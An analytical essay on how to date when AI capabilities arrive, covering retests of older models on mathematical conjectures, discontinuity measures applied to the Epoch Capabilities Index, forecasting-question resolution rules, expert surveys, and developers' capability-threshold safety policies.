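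Checking the output of the eight runs would take a lot of work. At least half of the runs would start from a false premise, and a model told that a proof exists may well write something that looks like a proof. Price says he can't verify the final solutions himself and relies on mathematicians whom Barreto finds. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

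Ma's retest supports the claim that GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by late April 2026, could disprove the conjecture if somebody told it which way to look and probably also which of its own ideas to pursue. With enough runs and a good checker, it might have done so without that help, but Ma did not test this. The internal model needed less help and succeeded about half the time on its largest budget. The two dates are less than a month apart, but they have very different implications for the new model, which may have made an existing ability more reliable and easier to draw out.

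### Two further attempts

A single conversation with hints from a mathematician is weak evidence, so it is useful that others have tried to automate the process. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) deals with a related conjecture by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi that, roughly, a set of numbers can't have both few sums and few products. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, had disproved the version for real numbers with techniques related to those in the unit-distance proof.

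Huang wrote separate prompts, each general enough for any problem, that ask GPT-5.5 Pro for a plan, a proof and a review of the proof. The model produced a correct disproof in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it reported a gap that it could not close. Some of the seven proofs resemble the known construction and others take a different approach, which is some evidence that the model was not reciting an argument it had seen. Huang describes the study as free of contamination. However, even a general prompt contains a hint if the problem is already stated as something to disprove.

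With only eight trials, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Even the low end is close to the kind of 50% threshold that METR uses. The result therefore gives evidence of reliability that Ma's single success does not, though for a different problem.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that coordinates many copies of a model on long mathematical problems. Its developers ran it on the unit-distance problem with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. Over 15 rounds, the harness passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The developers describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound of the right kind, which is a weaker claim than having proved it.

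If the draft is correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro could reach the disproof with the right harness. The capability would then date back to that model's release, unless the harness counts as a new system, as it would for Harding and Sharadin. Elaborate harnesses also take time to build, and a developer who knows that a problem has a solution knows when it is worth continuing.

### Where retests go wrong

Some models are no longer available to test. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outsiders can't test how well the 2020 weights solved problems in steps. Companies may keep old weights, but only their own staff can retest them. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can test it as long as they have a computer that can run it, which makes such models much better historical records.

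Later text can also contaminate a comparison, because a newer model may have read the answers in training. The unit-distance proof has been online since May 2026, so a model trained on text from after that date can't give clean evidence of whether it could have found the proof on its own. An older model's weights are frozen, but its results can still be contaminated if it can search the web or if the person writing the prompts has studied the solution.

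Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of contamination with AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition held in February 2025. They used each model's score on an older set of mathematics problems to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15), so the researchers found no clear sign of contamination but could not rule out a modest amount.

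Unequal effort is the hardest problem to avoid. Researchers adjust new methods to suit the newest models, which makes older ones look worse than they are. But once a result is famous, people may try very hard to get it from an older model, and failed attempts are less likely to become news. If ten people had given GPT-5.5 the same hint and nine had failed, Ma's success would look less impressive.

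The choice of problem, by contrast, puts older models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI announced a problem that its new model had solved, and nobody picked out problems that an older model happened to solve. A fairer experiment would give both models the same full set of problems, with the same prompts and budget. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported part of the data this would need. Its agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%) at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine.

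Prompt wording also makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the new model. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture after telling the model not to give up. To find out how much the new model contributed, somebody would have to give GPT-5.5 the same encouragement and the same amount of time.

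Hoel sees a similar pattern in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic presented a serious software flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and others later found the same flaw by searching thoroughly with existing models. He thinks the new model probably was better and that few people had previously spent serious resources looking. For mathematics, he accepts that some earlier version of ChatGPT could never have disproved Erdős's conjecture, however hard people tried. He says neither he nor anyone else has any idea which version that is.

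## Does the choice of date decide whether progress looks sudden?

If an older model could already have disproved Erdős's conjecture, that success belongs earlier on the graph of progress in mathematics. Moving a result in this way can create or remove a jump. People also divide the record into the years before and after some ingredient, such as chain of thought, and credit the ingredient with whatever follows. Changing the ingredient's date changes only this explanation, not the graph.

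### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years early an advance came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the size of the advance, divides it by the earlier rate of progress, and subtracts the time that has actually passed:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the old record

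Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The 200 extra units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large".

Because of the subtraction, progress that only catches up with the earlier trend doesn't count as a jump. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes at once, the measured jump is zero. The method also needs at least two earlier results to establish a trend.

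The size of a jump depends heavily on how the researchers draw that trend. They usually assume linear or exponential growth, and use judgement to decide where the trend begins. For the steamship *Great Eastern*, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a jump of about 400 years if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. The researchers therefore call a jump "robust" if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

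By its 2020 update, the AI Impacts investigation covered 38 trends, and 20 of them contained at least one substantial jump. Only ten events had produced a jump that was both large and robust. These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight.

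The two AI cases showed only modest jumps. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though that trend was based on only two years of competition results. The biggest jump by the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 came in 2007 and was worth a little over five years of progress.

### How far ahead of its time was o1-preview?

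The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark is

σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its score on the index), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply results improve as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark results alone, without using release dates. It then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, a five-point gain from 140 to 145 should raise a model's score from about 25% to about 48%.

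OpenAI released o1-preview, its first publicly available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI published a table in 2026 with the scores needed to measure the model's jump.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or about 3.0 points a year. o1-preview then added 5.8 points in 0.23 years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 1.9 years, so o1-preview was a jump of about 1.7 years ahead of the trend. The actual record went to o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, which scored 136.6, a jump of about two years.

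This is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. To make a ten-year jump, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model in the table to reach that score, in April 2026.

Even the figure of 1.7 years changes with the scores used and the choice of earlier trend. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which Epoch AI published earlier, gave slightly different scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 135.2 for o1-preview.

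| Earlier trend | Points per year | Jump at o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later scores | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier scores | 3.3 | 1.4 years |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier scores | 5.0 | 0.8 years |
| Epoch AI's fitted line up to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.4 years |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, earlier scores | 5.5 | 0.2 years |

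Most of the differences come from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its rivals that it topped the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. A trend that starts with GPT-4 therefore looks slow at first, which makes the later speed-up look sudden, while a trend that starts a year earlier includes GPT-4's own advance.

The last row of the table shows that a four-month difference in one model's release date can shrink o1-preview's jump from 1.4 years to about three months. The earlier scores list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 with a May 2024 release date, which would make it the record holder when o1-preview came out. The later table separates two versions of that model, one from May at 127.2 and one from late September at 132.7. Epoch AI had probably attached the May date to the September version's results.

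The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 in the later table runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was at the top of that range, the record did not rise between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and the formula divides by zero.

Not all scales show a jump, either. Epoch AI's earlier page also lists METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.7 minutes and o1-preview's was 22.2. Horizons had been growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year since GPT-4, so o1-preview was about three weeks behind the trend. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, passed o1-preview in October with 29.6 minutes.

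The post *General capability* raises a more general objection by comparing the index to IQ. A rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the assumptions of the test. If the index stretches the scale between 130 and 136, it would show a jump there that comes from the scale rather than the models. AI Impacts' conversion into years doesn't remove this problem, because the earlier rate was measured on a different part of the same scale.

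### What if the ingredient arrived earlier?

o1-preview is famous for chain of thought. Dated by the first public reasoning model, chain of thought arrived in September 2024, at a visible step in the index. Dated by the first controlled experiments, it arrived in January 2022, and dated by the first success in a text game, it arrived in July 2020. The earlier dates don't remove the step, but they put it years after the technique that supposedly caused it.

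Models did not suddenly become more useful in either of the earlier months. The players in 2020 relied on hints and repeated attempts, and the public could not use PaLM, the best model in the 2022 experiments.

The index has too little early data to confirm this. Epoch AI's longest series starts in December 2021 because Epoch AI left out the only two results it had from 2019 and 2020, so July 2020 is not on the graph. January 2022 has two earlier record holders, Gopher and GLaM, which is the minimum AI Impacts requires. But they came out five days apart and differ by five points, which implies a rate of more than 350 points a year. Any later advance would look slow by comparison.

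The record rises by nearly nine points between late January and mid-March 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out, but this is weak evidence for an effect of the January experiments. Epoch AI's interval for the January record holder, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127, which includes the whole interval for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's caution about scores from before 2023 seems well justified.

METR's series in the same source is no better. It has GPT-3, released in May 2020, at about nine seconds. The next model is GPT-4, released in March 2023, at more than five minutes. The series would not show a jump between those dates.

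Another reason a graph of this kind can't show the value of an undiscovered method is that AI Impacts records "the best known thing at each date, not the best possible thing", so a model's latent abilities enter the record only when somebody draws them out. If researchers retested the older models with later methods and entered those results at the original release dates, later jumps would shrink. As a hypothetical example, if better prompting had added three points to both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nothing to o1-preview, the earlier trend would still be 3.0 points a year, but o1-preview's lead would fall from 5.8 points to 2.8, and its jump from 1.7 years to 0.7.

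### Did progress speed up before the reasoning models?

Unlike AI Impacts, Epoch AI asked whether the *rate* of progress had changed. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records in the index, and the best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The two lines fitted the records better than a single line did.

This date makes it hard to credit the speed-up to o1-preview, which came out five months later. Epoch AI's range of plausible dates, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release. But a similar fit to METR's time horizons put the change in October 2024, a month after the release.

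But requiring the lines to meet can itself produce an early date. Suppose a record rises with slope *a*, jumps by *J* points at time *T*, and then rises with the steeper slope *b*. Two lines that must meet can't represent the jump. If the later line fits the later results, it crosses the earlier one at

T − J / (b − a)

With Epoch AI's slopes, *b* − *a* is about 7.1, so a jump of three points in September would move the bend about five months earlier, to April. If the Gemini score was wrongly dated, that would also move the bend earlier. A bend in April 2024 is therefore consistent with a change that came with the reasoning models, but it doesn't prove there was one.

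Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best overall was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. These lines showed a one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data don't settle the exact shape.

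The dates don't settle the cause of the progress, because Epoch AI notes that several changes came within the same few months. Developers spent more computing on each answer, made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and had models write long passages of reasoning. o1-preview combined all three. Calling the combination "chain of thought" credits the effects of all three changes to the oldest and cheapest one.

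The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reward training at the kind of work in WeirdML. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

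### How release dates turn gradual work into steps

Epoch AI and METR normally plot each model at its release date and keep only those that beat every earlier model. The record therefore stays flat between releases, even if laboratories' internal models are improving. A laboratory that improves its internal model by one point a month and releases a version every six months will appear to make no progress for half a year and then gain six points in a day.

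AI Impacts' formula works in this case: six points is six months of progress, and six months have passed, so the jump is zero. It fails when the delay before release changes. If a laboratory usually takes six months to release a model, and competition makes it release the next one in one month, the public sees five extra months of progress at once, even though progress inside the laboratory was normal. A longer delay would make progress appear to slow down.

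Epoch AI's data gives two dates for OpenAI's o3, which was announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. The previous OpenAI record holder, o1, came out on 17 December 2024. The later table puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, so the 4.4-point gain took three days if o3 is dated by its announcement and about four months if it is dated by its release.

| Date used for o3 | Time since o1 | Jump, if progress was 14 points a year |
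|---|---|---|
| Release | 120 days | None |
| Announcement | 3 days | Nearly four months |

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by fourteen points a year. If o3 is dated by its release, it arrived almost exactly when that trend predicted, but dating it by its announcement implies that OpenAI made nearly four months of progress in three days, which obviously did not happen. The announcement date is no more accurate than the release date as a record of when o3 began to work, and the version OpenAI released in April differed from the December preview.

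Historical records can also make progress look more sudden than it was. When AI Impacts knows only that an advance occurred between 2010 and 2015, it dates the advance to 2015, so several years of work appear at a single date. It also found two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that seemed to be over a thousand years ahead of their time, but thought that gaps in its knowledge of earlier machines could easily explain both.

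Frequent releases make progress look faster even if the models improve at the same rate. To check for this, Epoch AI also drew straight lines between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not count extra, and still found the acceleration. Release dates may therefore explain many of the individual steps, but probably not the change in slope since 2024.

### Two readings of the same record

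People who expect gradual progress can point to the weak versions that came before o1-preview, from the algebra system of 2017 to ChatGPT writing out steps unasked. The jump when reasoning models arrived was at most about two years of progress by any reasonable estimate, less than half the size of the 2007 jump in chess. METR's measure shows no jump. This is close to what Christiano predicted. Reasoning models were also slower and more expensive to run, and the index doesn't account for price, so the jump in value for money was presumably smaller than the jump in score.

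People who think AI is missing one last ingredient, and will improve abruptly once someone adds it, can reply that this counts the wrong thing. They expect the ingredient to be nearly useless for a long time before progress speeds up, and the record can be read that way. Some GPT-3 users were using chain of thought in July 2020, but for four years it made little visible difference to the overall pace. Then the index began to rise by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among other models.

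The record went from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. At the slower trend of six points a year, that would have taken until about the beginning of 2029. AI capabilities were therefore about two and a half years ahead of that trend, although no single release was anywhere near that far ahead of the previous one. This barely shows up in AI Impacts' formula, because the researchers accept a faster pace as the new normal after two surprising results in a row. They note changes of pace separately, and some of those changes followed famous inventions. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

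Both readings have trouble with part of the evidence. The gradual reading accounts well for the size of the steps, but continued ordinary work doesn't explain why the pace doubled. The four years that the missing-piece reading treats as useless did bring progress. Worked examples tripled PaLM's score on school mathematics in 2022, and by 2023 training on worked-out reasoning was standard practice. The rise was also narrower than that reading predicts. Yudkowsky's analogy was with humans, who became competent in very many fields at once, but the measured acceleration is clearest in subjects where a program can check the answers.

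The slower trend is itself a guess about how fast non-reasoning models would have improved if they had remained the main product. Epoch AI's series of record-setting non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by then developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning models.

On balance, the record supports both gradual steps and a real change of pace, at least in mathematics and programming. That conclusion doesn't depend on when chain of thought arrived, but the date does determine whether the change of pace came immediately afterward or four years later. Debating how useful the early versions of chain of thought were would settle more than debating which month they belong to.

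### Comparing models with and without the ingredient

One way to measure the ingredient's usefulness without choosing a date is to run the same model with and without it. Repeating this for models from different years would produce two performance curves. The vertical distance between them shows how much the ingredient helped at a given time, and the horizontal distance shows how long models without it took to catch up. If the vertical gap grows slowly, the ingredient was becoming more useful gradually. If the gap stays near zero for years and then opens within one generation of models, the missing-piece reading is much more plausible.

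In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues compared a few models of the time with and without chain of thought. Schick and colleagues did the same for tools by switching Toolformer's tool calls off and on. The weights stayed the same in both cases, so the difference in performance came from the chain of thought or the tool calls.

Chain of thought helped only the largest models of 2022, which fits the view that a capability appears suddenly once a model gains some missing component. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this pattern, though, because it can make steady improvement in each step look like a sudden gain.

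Epoch AI's index doesn't show how recent models compare with and without extended thinking. Its data list both kinds of results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the index combines them into one score per model. The nearest substitute is to compare the index's two series of record holders.

| Date | Best reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.7 | 3.9 points |
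| Late February 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 5.1 points |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model, matched o1-preview's score in February 2025, so by this measure o1-preview was about five months ahead of non-reasoning models. That is less than the 1.7 years from AI Impacts' formula because progress in non-reasoning models had also sped up, with a gain of nearly eight points between June 2024 and February 2025. The full o1 was further ahead, and no model in the non-reasoning series had matched it when the series ended.

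These models come from different companies and had different amounts of training, so the gap between them reflects more than reasoning. It also leaves out part of the effect of reasoning, because a "non-reasoning" model such as GPT-4.5 still writes out its working when a problem calls for it. The comparison is between long, trained reasoning and the shorter kind that had been ordinary since ChatGPT. Measuring how models do with no written steps would require making them answer immediately.

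Telling a reasoning model to answer at once, with the same weights, shows how much it relies on its written steps today. It doesn't show how good the model would have been if its developers had never thought of having it write out its reasoning, because they would have put the computing and effort into something else. The model might also do unusually badly without its steps because it was trained to use them, or unusually well if practice at long reasoning improved its quick answers too.

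Ingredients also depend on one another. Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of tasks with neither tools nor written reasoning, 30% with either one alone, and 70% with both. Adding either one to the bare model raises the score by 10 points, while removing either one from the model with both lowers it by 40. How much an ingredient appears to contribute therefore depends on the starting point, and it can seem to start mattering only on the date the other one became available.

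## How do people who must fix a date do it?

Researchers who plot AI progress can show how their results change under each candidate date, but people who have to settle a bet, switch on a safeguard or stop a payment need a single date. They agree in advance on a rule for choosing it, and their rules differ partly because a wrong date harms each of them in a different way.

| Who fixes the date | A capability counts from the day on which |
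|---|---|
| Forecasters on Metaculus | somebody publicly describes a system that meets a list of conditions, even if judges confirm it later |
| AI Impacts, in its surveys of researchers | a system could do the task, whether or not anyone adopts it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in their safety rules | the developer can no longer rule the capability out |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, in their 2025 contract | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel agrees |

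### A forecasting question with four conditions

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people estimate when events will happen and earn points for accuracy. About 1,800 of them have answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which a user named Anthony posted that January. In an earlier wording, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, Metaculus required one system that could do four things:

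- reliably pass a Turing test strict enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text with people and programs and try to tell them apart
- score at least 90% on Winogrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, or on something comparable
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
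- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

Separate systems had met or come close to most of these conditions long before mid-2026. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande and 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where the 75th percentile in 2016 was 600. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a character. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge in 2020. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that by early 2026 Ethan Mollick counted every condition except the Atari game as met.

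The question stayed open mainly because it requires a single system, and Agent57 can't read an exam paper. Agent57 also trained on billions of frames, while the question allows only 100 hours of practice, or about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post on a personal site, calls the question "resolved in spirit since 2020", but says the game and the demand for one unified system kept it open.

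The other conditions are less settled than Mollick's count suggests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. Nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more, so somebody would have to stage an equivalent. Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The SAT condition has also become hard to verify, because developers now train models on so much of the web that few could credibly promise their data contained fewer than ten SAT exams.

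Developers have little reason to clear up such doubts, since a company gains hardly anything by teaching its best model a video game from 1984. The question could therefore stay open long after some company could have met the conditions. But the conditions may also be too easy for anyone who aims at them. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* gives the example of training GPT-5 a little further on the SAT, Winogrande and the game. The same weights would then do all three, so the model would arguably count as unified without being much more general than before. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* describes a similar problem with the older test on which Winogrande is based. The test's designers wanted to prevent systems from succeeding through statistics gathered from text, but systems that used such statistics did far better than the designers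 expected.

By 26 October 2026, the question was still open, and the forecasts had moved back and forth.

| Date of the forecast | Median answer | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | not available |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

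In the last row, the middle half starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made. Metaculus forecasters were therefore placing about a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some may not have updated their answers, but the dating rule also makes such a forecast reasonable. The answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, and the judges can reach their verdict later. Someone who thought that a model announced in early September would eventually pass all four tests might sensibly have put some probability on September.

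The question resolves through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, and in a dispute its author and two AI experts vote. Because a press release or talk is enough, people outside the company don't need access to the system. If someone used a new method to get an old model to meet the conditions, the date would presumably be when that result was described, since the public must learn of the capabilities as well as the system. By this rule, GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic dates from July 2020 at the earliest, even if the model could already do it in June.

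Detailed conditions stop people from arguing afterwards about what they had meant by "AGI". A question on Manifold, a site where people trade play money on predictions, lacked such conditions. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve on whether "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One trader refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased. When the question opened, Metaculus' median forecast for weak AGI was 18 October 2025, but no system had met the conditions by that date.

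Forecasters can also write limits on outside help into a question. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The prediction allowed no special fine-tuning and only a generic harness that gave no more help than an existing Pokémon harness. Forecasters can also limit when the model was built. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders discussed a rule that developers must have built the system before the contest. One argued that if o3 won gold on the 2024 problems, but no model built before the 2025 contest did so on the 2025 problems, the answer should be no. Such a rule keeps out models that may have seen the solutions, but it also excludes some genuine successes.

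A date from the Metaculus question would be a poor guide to economic change or danger. It would depend on when one company's system met a list of criteria that reflect what people found difficult in 2020, and on when somebody made the effort to prove it.

### What experts mean by "feasible"

A forecasting question needs an event that judges can observe, but a survey can ask about something nobody observes directly. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers and tells them to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Its 2023 survey counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not the laboratory would choose to.

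By that standard, a capability can arrive up to a year before anyone demonstrates it. A first demonstration shows that a task was feasible by then, but not how much earlier it became feasible. This makes the forecasts hard to score. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that its 2,778 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. If a model did so in 2026, we would know that the task was feasible by then, and the median forecast could have been too late. If no model had done so by 2029, some respondents could still say that a laboratory might have managed it.

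The survey's two broadest questions show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
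|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The medians are 69 years apart, although the questions seem nearly the same. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore changed the median more than a year of rapid AI progress did.

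Nobody knows exactly why the answers to the two questions differ. AI Impacts put them to different people, so individual respondents weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Before answering about full automation, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had to name one likely to be among the last that machines could do. This may have led them to picture an especially difficult case. The word "occupation" may also have made them think of customers, employers and the law, even though the instructions said to ignore adoption.

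AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, such as 50%, and others for the chance that it would be reached by a given year. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so that the result would not depend on a single way of asking.

Agreement among experts can also serve as the dating rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050. To count as AGI, AI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Since the panel has to be convinced, this date would normally come after feasibility. Metaculus' own question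 about "general" AI had a median of November 2030 in October 2026, but both the question and the forecasters were different, so wording alone can't explain the twenty-year gap.

AI Impacts separates feasibility from adoption, so its respondents can forecast AI progress without also forecasting labour law or consumer taste. Its median of 2047 shouldn't be used to predict when most workers will lose their jobs, because respondents were told to leave out the delays that would matter most to workers. The 2116 figure comes from one of two wordings of the question, and anyone who cites it to show that AI is far away should explain why that wording is better.

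### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Survey respondents lose little if they are wrong, but a company may do irreversible harm by releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Developers therefore follow the rule that uncertainty is a reason to act.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and ties them to levels of protection. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of measures for models that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Under its policy, the higher level applies if a model reaches a threshold or if Anthropic has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. The company had shown this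 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The protections Anthropic put in place included classifiers that watched conversations and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, because the weights are so large that stealing them would take a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how "the model reached ASL-3" differs from treating the model as if it had. The protections are the same in both cases, but in the first Anthropic claims to know that the model passed the threshold.

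OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. High requires safeguards before release, while Critical requires them during development too. In the April 2025 version, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. It also paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, as OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it restricted access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

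These two dates are 25 days apart. In August, OpenAI's evidence was no longer good enough to rule out the capability, and in September the company decided that the model had it. The gap may reflect the time spent on testing and deliberation more than any change in what Astra could do.

A simple calculation shows why such a rule should err early. Let *C* be the cost of protecting a model that turns out not to need it, and *L* the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected. Protection is worthwhile when the probability that the model has the capability is greater than

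C / L

If the harm is 100 times the cost of the protections, the company should apply them once the probability that the capability is present reaches 1%. A search that finds nothing rarely brings the probability that low. Evaluators who start at 50% would need a search that detects the capability about 99% of the time when it is present. They may therefore find nothing alarming and still be right to apply the protections.

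The rule errs early only if the company recognises its own uncertainty. If evaluators use weak prompts and conclude too confidently that a model is far below the threshold, the protections will come late. People also often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so a test that was adequate in May may not be adequate in November. Some developers have therefore required new tests after a certain amount of progress or time:

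| Policy | When to test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After each doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After each sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation |

Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. It counts a better method much as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain does. By their estimate, chain-of-thought prompting alone gave a larger gain on school mathematics than any of the triggers in the table. But nobody could count that gain until someone had found the method and measured its effect. Anthropic used calendar time to track progress in elicitation because it had no better way to measure it. The company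 rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the table does not describe its current rules.

If OpenAI had retested GPT-3 every six months from June 2020, the first retest would have come in December 2020, five months after players of AI Dungeon began getting worked solutions. Evaluators who followed the right forums would have known to ask for steps. Those who relied on academic papers would have missed the method then and in June 2021, and would probably have caught it in December 2021, just after *Show Your Work* appeared. A six-month schedule limits how long a known method can go untested, but evaluators can still miss methods they haven't heard of.

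Retesting also helps only if the developer can still act on the result, which is hard once it has published the weights.

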